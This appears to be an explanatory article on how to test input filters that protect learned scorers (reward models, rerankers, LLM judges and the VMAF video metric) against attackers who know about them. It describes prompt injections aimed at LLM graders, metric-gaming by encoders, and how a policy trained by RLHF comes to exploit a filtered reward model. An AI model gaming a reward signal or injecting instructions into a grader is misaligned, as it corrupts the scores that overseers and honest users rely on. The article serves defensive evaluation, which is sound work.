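# Testing input filters for learned scoring models against attackers who know about the filter

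## What a learned scorer is, and what a filter in front of it does

A learned scorer is a machine-learning model that maps an input to a number, or to a preference between two inputs. Its developers fit it to human judgements so that it can replace human judges where they would be too slow or too expensive. Scorers mark exam answers, order search results, compare video encoders and supply the training signal for chatbots. Money, grades or visibility often depend on the score, which gives some people a reason to seek a high score for an input that does not deserve one.

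One defence is an input filter, which changes or refuses inputs before they reach the scorer and leaves the scorer's weights (the numbers set by training) unchanged. The main alternative is adversarial fine-tuning, which trains the scorer further on inputs built to fool it. Both are hard to test reliably. For example, a filter that stops every known attack may stop hardly any of the attacks designed to get past it.

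### Four kinds of scorer

A reward model scores a language model's response to a prompt. Developers train it on pairs of responses, one chosen and one rejected. They then use it in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a stage of training that pushes a language model towards responses with high scores. A reward model can also pick the best of several drafts.

In a search engine, a fast first search fetches candidate passages, and a reranker then sorts them by predicting each passage's relevance from the query and passage together. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin, 2026) treats rerankers and reward models as one family because in both, a text's success or failure depends on whether it outscores another text.

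An LLM judge is a large language model prompted to grade a single answer or pick the better of two. Benchmarks such as MT-Bench use judges to compare chatbots. Alibaba Cloud sells access to a judge, and *LLMs Cannot Reliably Judge (Yet?)* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes attacking it through its public interface.

Image-quality metrics estimate how good a picture looks to a viewer. Some compare a degraded picture with the original, while others use only the degraded picture. Netflix's VMAF (Video Multi-method Assessment Fusion) compares degraded video with the original. It computes several features of each frame and combines them using a regression fitted to viewers' ratings. Netflix's uses for VMAF include evaluating codecs, the programs that compress and decompress video.

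### What a false high score is worth

A student whose essay is scored by an LLM judge controls every word of it, and a vendor who submits a model's answers to a benchmark has the same control. Li and colleagues call an attack by someone in this position a content-author attack. Digital signatures and encrypted channels don't prevent it, because the manipulated text comes from the person entitled to submit it. In the paper's opening example, a minimal change to a text raises the judge's score from 9.3 to 10.0. The example doesn't show how often such attacks succeed, but a gain of 0.7 points may be enough to win a competition.

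An advertiser or a propagandist can plant a passage in a search engine's collection, worded so that it ranks first for chosen queries. Tamber and colleagues point out that failure is unusually easy to define in search, because an irrelevant passage should not outrank a relevant one, whatever their topics.

Video compression provides a well-documented example. The open-source AV1 video encoder libaom has an option called "tune=vmaf" that sharpens the picture before compressing it. One of VMAF's features measures how much fine detail survives, and equals 1 for a perfect copy. Sharpening can push that feature above 1, which raises the final score. In a Netflix memo, *On VMAF’s property in the presence of image enhancement operations*, Li (2020) compared two encodings of a single frame at the same compression setting, with the usual score cap of 100 turned off. The frame scored 104.8 with tune=vmaf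 and 95.1 without it. When Li removed the credit for enhancement, the version encoded with tune=vmaf scored lower, at 87.7 compared with 93.4.

Whether this counts as faking is open to argument. Li does not call the option cheating, and moderate sharpening can please viewers. *Guardians of Image Quality* (Gushchin, Abud and colleagues, 2024) lists it as a case of developers inflating a score, and viewers' judgements mostly support that view. In *Hacking VMAF and VMAF NEG*, Siniukov, Antsiferova and colleagues (2021) tuned ordinary contrast and sharpening operations to raise VMAF, in the best case by 218.8%. The 114 online participants who compared a sample of the results mostly found the processed videos no better than the originals or worse, although one tone-mapping method did well. The same paper cites a result from libaom's developers that shows why preprocessing is appealing. At equal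 VMAF, their encoder used 37.91% less data with preprocessing and 4.69% less without it.

Netflix responded with VMAF NEG ("no enhancement gain"), which limits how much added contrast can raise the score. NEG changes the scorer itself, so it is not a filter. Siniukov and colleagues could still raise the NEG score by up to 23.6%. AOMedia, the industry alliance behind AV1, then added a mode to its libaom encoder that optimizes for NEG. The code change, *Add tune=vmaf_neg mode*, makes the encoder sharpen each frame in small steps and recompute the score after each one, until the score stops rising or the loop reaches twenty steps. AOMedia reports a gain of 1.8% on VMAF NEG over a fixed amount of sharpening. Developers can exploit a metric in this way without malicious intent, and they still tune encoders to VMAF. The release notes for *SVT-AV1 v4.2.0* (2026), another AOMedia encoder for AV1,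 announce a VMAF mode that aims to save about 15% of the data at equal VMAF.

### Two kinds of filter

A rewriting filter replaces the input with a cleaned version. For images it may compress the picture as a JPEG, blur it, resize it or pass it through a neural denoiser. For text it may paraphrase, or re-tokenise, which means cutting the words into different pieces before the model processes them. If $f$ is the scorer and $P$ the rewriting filter, an input $x$ no longer receives the score $f(x)$ but

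$$f(P(x)).$$

The filtered scorer is the system made up of the filter and the scorer. Every claim about robustness has to be about this system, because it is what an attacker faces.

A rejecting filter either passes an input to the scorer unchanged or blocks it. It computes a suspicion value $M(x)$ and compares it with a threshold $\tau$. If $M(x) \le \tau$, the scorer returns $f(x)$; if $M(x) > \tau$, the input gets no score. A common choice for $M$ is perplexity, which measures how improbable a text is according to a language model. Strings that an automatic search has assembled from odd fragments tend to have very high perplexity.

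In an invented example, a student hands in an answer worth 5 out of 10 and adds a string of fragments that would raise an undefended judge's mark to 9. The platform first computes the answer's perplexity. If the string pushes it over the threshold, the answer goes to a teacher and the attack fails. If the perplexity stays just under the threshold, a paraphrasing model rewrites the answer, which makes the string harmless, and the judge gives 5. The same defenses can hurt a second student who hands in an honest answer full of chemical formulas. The perplexity filter may block the answer, or the paraphrase may drop the step that earned the marks, so that $f(P(x))$ is lower than $f(x)$ even though there was no attack.

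Gushchin and colleagues write down what a perfect rewriting filter for images would do. Given an attacked image $x'$ made from a clean image $x$, it would return the image $x''$ that minimises

$$|f(x'') - f(x)| + \lambda\,\rho(x'', x),$$

where $\rho$ measures the distance between two images and $\lambda$ sets how much that distance matters. The result should score like the clean image and also look like it. The difficulty is that a working filter receives only $x'$. It has no access to $x$, and cannot compute either term. JPEG compression and its relatives are therefore guesses: they remove the sort of thing that attacks have tended to add, and hope that honest images can spare it.

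### The attacker's problem, and the other defence

Without a filter, the attacker looks for the allowed input with the highest score. With a rewriting filter in place, the problem becomes

$$\max_{x'\,:\,\rho(x',x)\le\varepsilon} f(P(x')),$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the largest change allowed. With a rejecting filter the attacker maximises $f(x')$ under the extra condition that $M(x') \le \tau$.

Requiring an altered input to stay close to the original is sensible for images but works poorly for text, where a single "not" can reverse the meaning and an added paragraph can leave an essay as weak as before. For both, the change should not make the input truly better, or it would deserve the higher score. Tamber and colleagues handle this by starting their editing attacks from an irrelevant passage or a rejected response, and counting a success only when the edited passage ranks first or the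 edited response beats the chosen one.

A little rewriting shows what a filter can and cannot achieve. Call the set of allowed inputs $S$, and call the set of everything that the filter can produce from them $P(S)$. Then

$$\max_{x'\in S} f(P(x')) = \max_{z\in P(S)} f(z).$$

The filter protects the scorer only to the extent that $P(S)$ leaves out the inputs that $f$ overrates. Strong JPEG compression discards much of an image's fine detail, so it destroys many attacks made of faint pixel noise. But a broad shift in contrast survives compression nearly intact, so the filter barely hinders an attacker if the scorer overrates contrast. $P(S)$ can also contain inputs that were never in $S$, so a careless filter may give the attacker a new way to get a high score.

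Adversarial fine-tuning leaves the input alone and changes $f$. Let $\omega$ stand for the scorer's weights, $y$ for the correct score of an input $x$, $\mathcal{D}$ for the distribution of training data, and $\mathcal{L}$ for the loss, a number that grows as the scorer's output moves away from what it should be. The aim is then

$$\min_{\omega}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim \mathcal{D}}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}\mathcal{L}\big(f_{\omega}(x+\delta),\,y\big)\Big].$$

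The inner maximisation finds the permitted change $\delta$ that does the most damage to each training input. The outer minimisation chooses the weights that make the average damage over the data as small as possible. Nobody can solve the inner maximisation exactly for a large model, so developers run a particular attack instead, and the scorer becomes robust to that attack and perhaps to similar ones. The choice of attack and loss makes a large difference to the result.

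A filter can go in front of an existing scorer without any retraining, but it may damage honest inputs and miss more advanced attacks. Fine-tuning the scorer takes more computation and may make it worse at its ordinary job. With either defence, an attacker can still search for an input that maximises the score, so the value of a test depends on how hard the tester searched for one.

### Static and adaptive attacks

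A static attack takes no account of the defence. Often it is a fixed set of inputs that fooled an earlier, undefended scorer, and the tester runs them through the filter. An adaptive attack targets the whole defended system. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), an influential paper on image classifiers, adds that the attacker builds the attack after the defender has completely specified the defence, uses knowledge of it, and is limited only by the threat model, the agreed statement of what the attacker wants, knows and can do. If the defender then changes the filter, the old attack no longer counts as adaptive, and the test starts again.

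The formula above shows why static tests, which reuse stored attacks, make a filter look stronger than it is. A stored attack is one member of $S$, so its score after filtering cannot exceed the maximum over $S$. It may be far lower, because the attacker maximised $f(x')$ rather than $f(P(x'))$. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) measured this gap for twelve defences of chatbots and software agents. Two of the defences, which try to keep a model from following instructions hidden in outside text, let through as little as 1% of a benchmark's static attacks, but a search adapted to each defence succeeded more than 95% of the time. These systems are not scorers, so the percentages do not carry over to a filtered judge or metric, but testing one only on static attacks has the same flaw.

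A defence may still be weak even if its paper reports an adaptive test. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, got past thirteen published defences whose developers had attempted adaptive tests of their own. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, call resistance to non-adaptive attacks "necessary but not sufficient". It therefore seems right to use stored attacks as a first check, rejecting any filter that fails and testing the rest against properly designed adaptive attacks.

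Since the nineteenth century, security engineers have declined to rely on attackers not knowing about a defence. *La cryptographie militaire* (Kerckhoffs, 1883) required that a military cipher system's tables, code-books and devices need no secrecy and could fall into enemy hands without harm. Only the key had to stay secret. An army has to give the rest to many people, and may lose a set in any engagement. *Kerckhoffs’ Principle* (Petitcolas, 2023) gives the modern version, that security must lie in the choice of keys alone and everything else should count as public knowledge. The argument suits input filters well because there are few popular ones, their code is often public, and an attacker who does not know which one is running can try the likely candidates.

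The principle still allows small secrets. Carlini and colleagues require that the defender can easily replace such a secret and that an attacker cannot extract it by querying the system. Randomness drawn afresh for each input can meet both conditions. The threshold $\tau$ of a rejecting filter seems a worse candidate. The operator can easily change it, but anyone who can submit many inputs and see which are rejected will soon be able to estimate it roughly. A test report has to state how much the attacker knows beyond the general design, because this varies from case to case.

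There is also an attacker to whom secrecy makes no difference at all. In RLHF the language model under training, which the field calls the policy, produces responses, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm adjusts the policy's weights to make high-scoring responses more likely. Tamber and colleagues describe the policy as an adaptive adversary of the reward model. Their remark concerns the reward model alone, but the step to a filtered one is short. Suppose the developers put a rewriting filter in front of the reward model during training. Writing $\pi_\theta$ for the policy with weights $\theta$, the training algorithm now pursues

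$$\max_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\pi_\theta}\big[f(P(x))\big],$$

which is the attacker's problem again, with the filter inside it. The algorithm needs no gradients from $f$ or $P$ and no description of either, only the final number. If some habit of phrasing survives the paraphraser and still earns an undeserved reward, training will tend to strengthen it whenever the policy happens to produce it. A rejecting filter whose refusals count as low reward exerts the same pressure, this time towards responses that stay under the threshold. Nasr and colleagues use this mechanism on purpose: one of their standard attacks trains a language model by reinforcement learning to propose inputs that defeat a given defence.

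It therefore matters whether the filter was in place while the policy was learning. If the developers add the filter only after training, it receives responses optimised against $f$ alone, much as it would in a test on stored attacks. Once they move the same filter into the training loop, the policy learns to optimise its responses against $f(P(x))$, and a good result from the earlier arrangement is no longer evidence about the new one.

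## Decide what the attacker knows and may change

A policy trained with RLHF gets a score for every response but no description of the filter. A student who has read the filter's source code but is allowed only one answer gets almost no feedback. Both can produce adaptive attacks, but a test designed around one may poorly predict how well the filter works against the other.

The tester has to write a threat model before choosing any attacks. Carlini and colleagues regard the threat model as part of the defence. They warn that without one, a claim of robustness is often either impossible or trivially easy to refute.

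### Knowledge of the filter and access to the scorer

What an attacker knows about the filter is separate from what they can get out of the scorer, but the term "white-box" is often used without distinguishing the two. Carlini and colleagues use it for an attacker with full knowledge of the defended system. *Minimal Cascade Gradient Smoothing for Fast Transferable Preemptive Adversarial Defense* (2024) uses it for an attacker who has the classifier's architecture and gradients but is unaware of the defence. By the definitions used here, a test against this second attacker is static, even though the attacker can see every weight in the classifier.

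Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, defined three levels of attacker knowledge for testing detectors placed in front of image classifiers. The zero-knowledge attacker was unaware of the detector. The limited-knowledge attacker knew the detection scheme and how the defender had trained it, but had neither the trained detector nor the exact training data. The perfect-knowledge attacker had the detector's parameters. Carlini and Wagner included the zero-knowledge case only to show that some defences failed even there. Carlini and colleagues report that the two regret not making this explicit and discourage others from citing their paper to support zero-knowledge tests. For input filters, it helps to add an attacker who suspects that some filter is running but doesn't know which.

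For access, Nasr and colleagues, in their study of chatbot defences, distinguish attackers who can compute gradients, attackers who get scores or probabilities with each reply, and attackers who get only the final output. With a scorer the final output is often a score already. A mark out of ten gives the attacker something to climb, while a verdict that answer A beats answer B gives much less. Crossing the two scales gives twelve kinds of attacker:

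| Knowledge of the filter | Scorer's weights and gradients | A score for each query | Only the final decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaware of it | Optimises against $f$ alone and hopes that the result survives $P$ | Searches the live system, wasting queries on changes that $P$ removes | Makes the same search with less information per reply |
| Aware that one exists | Prepares inputs that work against several likely filters | Looks for changes that leave the score untouched, to identify $P$ | Does so with borderline inputs, where a small change flips the decision |
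| Knows its type, but not its settings or random draws | Optimises over a range of settings and draws | Estimates the settings, then optimises | Estimates the settings at a higher cost in queries |
| Knows everything | Optimises $f(P(x'))$ directly | Runs $P$ privately and uses queries only to learn about $f$ | Does the same, with slower progress |

If the filter is random, a threat model that says the attacker knows "everything" should also state whether that includes both the values of the random draws and their distribution, or only the distribution. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* lists these as separate things that a defender may reveal or hide.

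Few testers will need all twelve. The attacker with full knowledge and the scorer's weights matters most, because every other attacker in the table has a subset of the same information. The tester should then add the case closest to the real deployment. According to the same paper, the threat model for that case should grant the attacker at least the model's architecture, its training algorithm and the ability to send queries.

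### A threat model that a test can refute

*Towards more Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (2023) separates what attackers know from what they can alter, and observes that researchers often treat each as either present or absent. A test needs limits on both. The tester has to specify which changes are allowed, how many queries and how much computation the attacker gets, and what counts as success.

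Write $s(x)$ for the score that the whole filtered scorer gives to $x$, and $m$ for the smallest gain worth having. Over $N$ attempts, the attack success rate is

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\big[\,s(x'_i)-s(x_i)\ge m\,\big],$$

where the bracket counts 1 if the condition holds and 0 if it doesn't. Both scores go through the filter. Suppose that a paraphraser costs every honest answer half a mark, so that an answer worth 5.0 without the filter gets 4.5 with it. An attack that brings the filtered mark back to 5.0 appears to gain nothing if the tester compares it with the unfiltered mark, although it has put the student half a mark ahead of honest classmates.

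Li, Filippov and colleagues (2026) defined a threat model for LLM graders in *“Important” You should give me full credits!*. Their attacker is a student who submits once, receives only the final mark, and doesn't know the underlying model, its instructions or the marking rubric. The student leaves the answer intact and adds a block of text, the same for every question. Any rise in the mark counts as a success. They tested three ways of producing this text against five grading models, using 30 questions with 100 student answers each. On average, 56.9% of attempts succeeded.

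They criticise an earlier study, *GradingAttack* (2026), for measuring success by the loss of grading accuracy. That criticism seems right, since a student gains nothing from a mark that is too low. They also object that its attacker can tailor the text to the question. This objection is fair for closed examinations but weaker for homework, where students have the question in front of them.

Their own criterion is generous to the attacker because an LLM's marks may vary from one run to the next, so some of the rises could be chance. On one dataset, text that another model had automatically refined raised GPT-5-mini's mark for 28.8% of answers, but the average gain was only 3% of the mark range and was not statistically significant. Setting $m$ at a full mark would remove many accidental successes, and resubmitting unaltered answers would show how many remain.

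The refined text came out of repeated trials against one of the graders, Gemini-3-Flash, using answers to 20 other questions. A student who submits only once in the exam may therefore have practised many times beforehand, so the budget should count practice and live queries separately. One capable person can also write text that works on any question and share it with a thousand students, so the test should assume the attacker knows as much as the best-equipped author rather than a typical student.

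Take an invented platform that marks science answers out of 10. In front of the judge it runs an injection detector, a rejecting filter that looks for text addressed to the judge instead of the question. Its operator might write:

- Knowledge: the attacker has the detector's public weights and knows which model is judging, but doesn't know the threshold, the rubric or the judge's instructions.
- Access: each submission returns a mark or a notice of rejection.
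- Allowed changes: up to 150 words before or after the answer. The answer stays as it was, and the added words must not help to answer the question.
- Budget: 500 practice submissions on other questions, 24 hours on one GPU, and one live submission per answer.
- Success: a mark at least 1 point above the one that the same answer gets without the addition, with both marks averaged over five runs. A rejected answer counts as a failed attempt.
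- Claim: no attack within these limits succeeds on more than 5% of the 300 test answers.

One attack that stays within the limits and succeeds on 30 of the 300 answers refutes the claim. The success rate depends on the rule for counting rejected answers. If the detector blocks 240 answers and 30 of the other 60 gain a mark, the attack succeeds on 10% of all attempts but on half of the answers that got through. The operator should publish both figures.

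Li, Filippov and colleagues tested detectors of this kind. The best, PIGuard, caught 93.9% of answers with handwritten instructions to the grader and 78.1% of those with a long list of fabricated grading examples. Another detector, OSS-Guard, caught 95.8% of the answers with instructions but only 3.3% of those with fabricated examples. With PIGuard in place, the fabricated examples still raised between 14.8% and 23.0% of marks, depending on the grader. The researchers calculated this by giving each blocked answer its original mark, which assumes that someone can remove the added text perfectly. None of the three attacks was designed to get past a detector. The figures therefore show results against an attacker unaware of the filter, and the operator could not use them to support the claim in the list.

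### What ignorance of the filter costs an attacker

An early comparison is *FAdeML* (Khalid, Hanif and colleagues, 2018), which tested three standard attacks on a network that recognises German traffic signs. The attacks aimed to make the network misread signs, for example to read a stop sign as a 60 km/h limit. Smoothing filters, which average each pixel with its neighbours, undid the attacks when the noise passed through them. When the researchers calculated the noise with the filter included, the misreadings returned. Most of the results are in plots with few exact numbers, so the paper is better evidence that the effect exists than of its size.

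They also varied where the attacker adds the noise. The noise worked without any adjustment when it was added after the filter. People who submit essays or videos can't normally add noise there, so test inputs for a filtered scorer should pass through the filter.

In *Preprocessors Matter! Realistic Decision-Based Attacks on Machine Learning Systems*, Sitawarin, Tramèr and Carlini (2022) measured how much attacks weaken when the attacker doesn't know how a system preprocesses its inputs. The attackers could send images to a classifier and see only the label it returned. The researchers measured an attack's strength by the average size of the change needed to alter the label, so a smaller number means a stronger attack. One standard attack needed a change of 3.7 on the classifier alone and 28.5 when the system resized or compressed images first.

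Many different inputs become the same image after preprocessing. Shrinking a picture from 1,024 to 224 pixels a side by the simplest method keeps about one pixel in 21 and ignores the rest. An attacker who doesn't know this uses most of the queries, and most of the allowed change, on pixels that can't affect the label. Cropping a 256-pixel square to 224 pixels a side wastes less. It should make an unaware attack about 14% less efficient, because $\sqrt{256^2/224^2}-1\approx 0.14$, and the measured losses were between 8% and 16%.

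The researchers then built attacks that take the preprocessing into account. The figures below are for one attack algorithm, which needed a change of 3.6 with no preprocessing:

| Preprocessing | Unaware attack | Aware attack |
|---|---|---|
| Resizing, 1,024 to 224 pixels | 16.5 | 3.7 |
| JPEG compression, quality 60 | 9.2 | 1.5 |
| One neural compressor | 33.8 | 12.6 |

Against resizing, the attack regained nearly all its strength when the attacker knew about the filter. Against JPEG compression, the aware attack needed a smaller change than it did against the unfiltered classifier, so by this measure the filter made the system weaker. The neural compressor still appeared to give some protection, although that may reflect the limits of this attack as much as the strength of the compressor. In the two cases the researchers plotted, the unaware attack levelled off after about 10,000 queries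 and never matched the aware one.

An attacker who doesn't know a model's preprocessing may soon learn it by querying the model. Sitawarin and colleagues tried to identify the preprocessing of models on Hugging Face, a public model-hosting site, using only the labels the models returned. They first found two almost identical images that received different labels, so nearly any further change would alter one of the labels. Then they changed both images in ways that a suspected preprocessor would erase. If the labels stayed the same, the guess was probably right. This took about 50 queries for common resizing settings, 52 for cropping, 70 for JPEG quality, and 632 on average when the attacker had to consider every plausible image size.

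The procedure works only if the real preprocessor is on the attacker's list of guesses. A scorer that returns an exact number might make the search easier, because any change in the score would rule out a guess. A paraphraser that words its output differently each time would make the search harder, but these experiments did not test one.

### What secrecy is worth

Gmail used Magika, a Google model that recognises file types, to send attachments to the right malware scanner. Magika reads only 1,536 bytes of a file, 512 each from the beginning, middle and end. Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System*, found that Gmail was running the same weights that Google had published. With those weights, they could make Magika misidentify 90% of files by changing 13 bytes, without breaking the files.

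The researchers then tested what Google could gain by hiding part of the system. In one version, the defender secretly moved the positions from which the model takes its bytes. The attacker had to guess the positions, train a substitute model with them, and hope that a file changed to fool the substitute would also fool the real model. With a single substitute, this worked much less often. But when the researchers trained up to 4,096 substitutes with different positions and fooled them together, the success rate rose above 90%. Sending probe files to the real system narrowed down the positions and reduced the computation needed, though the attack still took more work than it did without the hidden positions.

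The researchers tested adversarial training separately. It helped against small changes, but the attacker's success rate approached 100% once they altered more bytes than the training attacks had.

Gmail eventually adopted a keyed filter that scrambles the selected bytes with one round of the AES cipher under a secret key. A model trained on scrambled bytes then identifies the file. Even with 512 substitute models trained under other keys, the attacker had to change 50 bytes to succeed 20% of the time. The researchers acknowledge that an attacker with the key, or with a large enough budget for direct queries, could still get through.

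Keeping only a key secret fits Kerckhoffs' principle better than hiding the design, but replacing the key may be slow. *Block-wise Image Transformation with Secret Key for Adversarially Robust Defense* (2020) describes an image filter with a public algorithm and a secret key, where changing the key requires retraining the model. Retraining a large LLM judge is hardly the easy replacement that Carlini and colleagues ask for, and it gives up a filter's main convenience.

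Keeping a filter secret may also provide no protection. *Attacks Meet Interpretability (AmI) Evaluation and Findings* (2023) describes Nicholas Carlini's test of AmI, a detector whose developers had claimed to catch at least 90% of one type of attack. Carlini ignored the detector and made images that strongly fooled the undefended network. By checking whether each image also fooled the defended system, and trying again if it didn't, he succeeded every time.

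The case for secrecy is that an operator doesn't have to stop every attacker. Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues (2025) argue that a defence is useful if it makes the model hard enough to attack that it is no longer the weakest part of the system. But *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* argues that lengthening an attack from one second to ten does not make a defence more robust, and Nasr and colleagues (2025) likewise give no credit to a defence that a cluster of GPUs can overcome in a day. Nasr and Carlini co-wrote both 2025 papers, and the two positions are compatible. A hidden filter may be well worth running, because many attackers are careless or short of money. But its secrecy should not improve the robustness figure, since a leaked configuration file or a few hundred queries could quickly remove the benefit.

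A test report can separate the filter's strength from the protection that secrecy adds. It can give the filter's success rate against an attacker who knows the filter, and the number of queries other attackers need to identify it. If identification takes 50 queries and the platform allows each account 10 a day, an attacker with one account needs five days to identify the filter, and an attacker with five accounts needs one day.

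## Measure the filter first on honest inputs and fixed attacks

Before running any adaptive attack, which takes more work, the tester scores a set of honest inputs and a set of stored attacks, both with and without the filter, and reports the filter's effect on each set.

### Four scoring runs

Let $x$ be an honest input and $x'$ an attacked version of it. The test compares four scores:

| | Without the filter | With the filter |
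|---|---|---|
| Honest inputs | $f(x)$: how good the scorer is to begin with | $f(P(x))$: how good it remains |
| Stored attacks | $f(x')$: whether the attacks work at all | $f(P(x'))$: whether they still work |

With a rejecting filter, the right-hand column also records which inputs the filter blocked.

Results with the filter mean little without runs that leave it out. If only 20% of the stored attacks fool the scorer without the filter, a success rate of 20% with it suggests that the filter did nothing. The tester should also compare the runs attack by attack. Suppose that 180 of 300 attacks succeed without the filter and 90 with it. Those 90 may include 10 that failed without the filter, which would mean that the filter turned harmless inputs into ones the scorer overrates.

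Everything else about the scorer has to stay the same across the four runs, including the instructions given to an LLM judge. According to the survey *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), the prompt template alone can change a judge's robustness by up to 40 percentage points. A tester who rewords the template when installing the filter could mistake the template's effect for the filter's.

The stored attacks need variety. *A Critical Evaluation of Defenses against Prompt Injection Attacks* (Jia, Shao and colleagues, 2025) criticises developers who judged a defence mainly by whether it resisted a single injected command, "Print exactly Hacked!". It also points out that an attacker needs only one attack that works. An average over attacks can hide that one. If nine attacks succeed 2% of the time and a tenth succeeds 90% of the time, the average is 10.8%. Reporting each attack's success rate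 separately, along with the share of inputs on which at least one attack succeeded, is better.

Benign utility is how well the defended system still handles honest inputs, and the right measure of it depends on the filter. For a filter that rejects inputs, Jia and colleagues use the false positive rate, the share of honest inputs that the filter blocks. The matching measure for attacks is the false negative rate, the share that the filter lets through. For a defence that changes the input or the model, they ask for absolute utility, measured against correct answers, as well as a comparison with some other model. The distinction matters for scorers too, because a filtered judge can agree with the unfiltered one on 95% of essays and still be poor if the unfiltered judge agrees with teachers on only 60% of them. The report should therefore give each judge's agreement with the teachers.

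### How far the score moves

A success rate counts the attempts that gained at least a set minimum, but doesn't measure how much they gained. *Machine-Assisted Grading of Nationwide School-Leaving Essay Exams with LLMs and Statistical NLP* (2026) describes adding one fixed instruction to exam essays, telling the LLM grader to award the highest mark. The grader's prompt had no protection against this. The essays gained between 2 and 16 points on a 27-point scale, with an average gain of 6.43. If success means gaining at least one point, the success rate is 100%. A filter that cut every gain to exactly one point would remove most of the benefit of cheating, but the success rate would still be 100%. The report therefore needs the average score shift and its spread as well as the success rate.

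Some attacks also change the quality of the text. An attacker may ask a language model to rewrite a weak translation so that the judge likes it better, and the rewriting may correct a few real mistakes. Part of the higher score is then deserved. Li, Xu and colleagues, whose attack on Alibaba's judge came up earlier, correct for this in RobustJudge, their automated framework for testing LLM judges. They take the change in score and remove the part that a real change in quality explains. In outline, with $s$ for the judge's score and $q$ for a separate estimate of quality on the same scale, the corrected shift is

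$$\big[s(x')-s(x)\big]-\big[q(x')-q(x)\big].$$

If the rewritten translation goes from 5 to 8 and the separate estimate rises by 1, the attack gained 2 undeserved points. The correction depends on $q$ being reliable. If the attack also inflates $q$, the subtraction will hide part of the attack's effect, and if $q$ misses real improvements, the subtraction will overstate it. Having people grade a sample of the attacked texts would help detect both problems. For an attack that only adds a command to the grader, the correction should be close to zero, which provides an easy check.

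### RobustJudge's results

The 2026 revision of RobustJudge tests eight defences against 15 attacks and shows a steep trade-off between stopping attacks and treating honest inputs well. Re-tokenisation stopped attacks well but treated honest inputs badly. A simple detector, which asks a language model whether the submission contains an attack, let more attacks through but did less damage to honest inputs. Delimiters, which mark where the submitted text begins and ends, kept 93.40% of benign utility but barely reduced attack success.

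| Defence | Attack success (%) | Benign utility kept (%) | Mean of attack success and lost utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | about 59.7 | 100 | about 29.9 |
| Simple LLM detector | 27.33 | 66.67 | 30.33 |
| Re-tokenisation | 16.79 | 29.67 | 43.56 |

Someone who looked only at attack success would choose re-tokenisation and get a judge that had lost over two thirds of its usefulness. The ranking may also not hold elsewhere. *When LLM Defenses Backfire* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested defences on six open chat models. Re-tokenisation made four of them accept more unsafe requests than they did with no defence. On one DeepSeek model, the rate rose from 18.09% to 33.17%. These were chatbots answering plainly unsafe questions, so the result doesn't contradict RobustJudge, but it is a good reason to test a filter on the scorer it will protect.

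Combining several defences does not guarantee success. In *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026), attacks on LLM judges still succeeded 42.1% of the time, plus or minus 6.8 points, with all the tested defences combined. That is far worse than the result for re-tokenisation alone in RobustJudge. The two tests used different attacks and judges, so the comparison mostly shows that an attack success rate means little without knowing which attacks produced it.

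### The trouble with a single index

Li, Xu and colleagues also combine attack success and utility into one risk index. The last column of the table reworks that index as a simple average of remaining attack success and lost utility, calculated from their figures. Lower is better. The detector scores 30.33, slightly worse than no defence at about 29.9, because it cuts attack success by about 32.4 points but lowers utility by 33.3 points.

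This doesn't show that the detector is useless. The order depends on the decision to weight the two numbers equally. Let $A$ be the remaining attack success and $U$ the utility kept, both as percentages, and give attacks a weight $w$ between 0 and 1:

$$R_w = wA+(1-w)(100-U).$$

Of the three options in the table, using no defence gives the lowest index when $w$ is below about 0.51. The detector gives the lowest index from there to about 0.78, and re-tokenisation does above that. The right $w$ depends on how common attacks are and how much harm each kind of error does, so the operator can't determine it by experimenting on the judge.

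If a successful attack and a mistreated honest submission are equally harmful, $w$ should equal the share of submissions that are attacks, so equal weighting assumes that half of all submissions are attacks. If only 100 of 10,000 submissions are attacks, the detector would prevent about 32 successes. If its loss of utility means that a third of honest submissions are mistreated, it would also mistreat 3,300 of them. The detector is then worth using only if a successful attack is at least roughly 100 times as harmful as a mistreated honest submission. That may be true of a medical licensing exam, but it seems unlikely for weekly homework.

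An operator can set a limit instead of choosing a weight. *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails* (Jawad, Landeau and colleagues, 2026) does this when choosing instructions for an LLM that blocks or allows each input. The method fixes the highest acceptable rate of missed attacks, then picks the instructions that block the fewest honest inputs. On four datasets, the chosen instructions stayed within the limit on held-out tests, and a looser limit let more honest inputs through.

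Their method also accounts for luck in a small test by using the Clopper–Pearson bound, which is the highest true failure rate reasonably compatible with the failures observed. The operator of the invented grading platform in the previous section claimed that attacks would succeed on no more than 5% of 300 test answers, so 15 successful attacks would satisfy the claim. But to say with 95% confidence that the rate on future answers is at most 5%, the operator can allow only 8. If the operator tries 20 filter settings and keeps the best, some may do well by chance. One of Jawad and colleagues' procedures corrects for this by dividing the permitted chance of error among the candidates, which lowers the limit to 5 successful attacks for 20 settings.

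The guarantee covers future attacks only if they come from the same distribution as the test attacks, so it does not cover an attacker who studies the filter and writes something new.

### False alarms when attacks are rare

Test sets often contain about as many attacks as honest inputs, while on a real platform attacks may be rare. Suppose a platform receives 10,000 submissions, 1% of which are attacks. Its detector catches 80% of attacks and raises a false alarm on 5% of honest submissions. It catches 80 of the 100 attacks and also flags 495 of the 9,900 honest submissions, so about 14% of its 575 flags are correct.

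The share of flags that are right is called precision. If $p$ is the share of inputs that are attacks, $t$ the share of attacks the filter catches and $a$ its false alarm rate, then

$$\text{precision}=\frac{p\,t}{p\,t+(1-p)\,a}.$$

Whether a precision of 14% is acceptable depends on what happens to flagged answers. If teachers spend two minutes on each one, they need about 19 hours to find the 80 cheats. If the platform gives every flagged answer a zero, it punishes 495 honest students.

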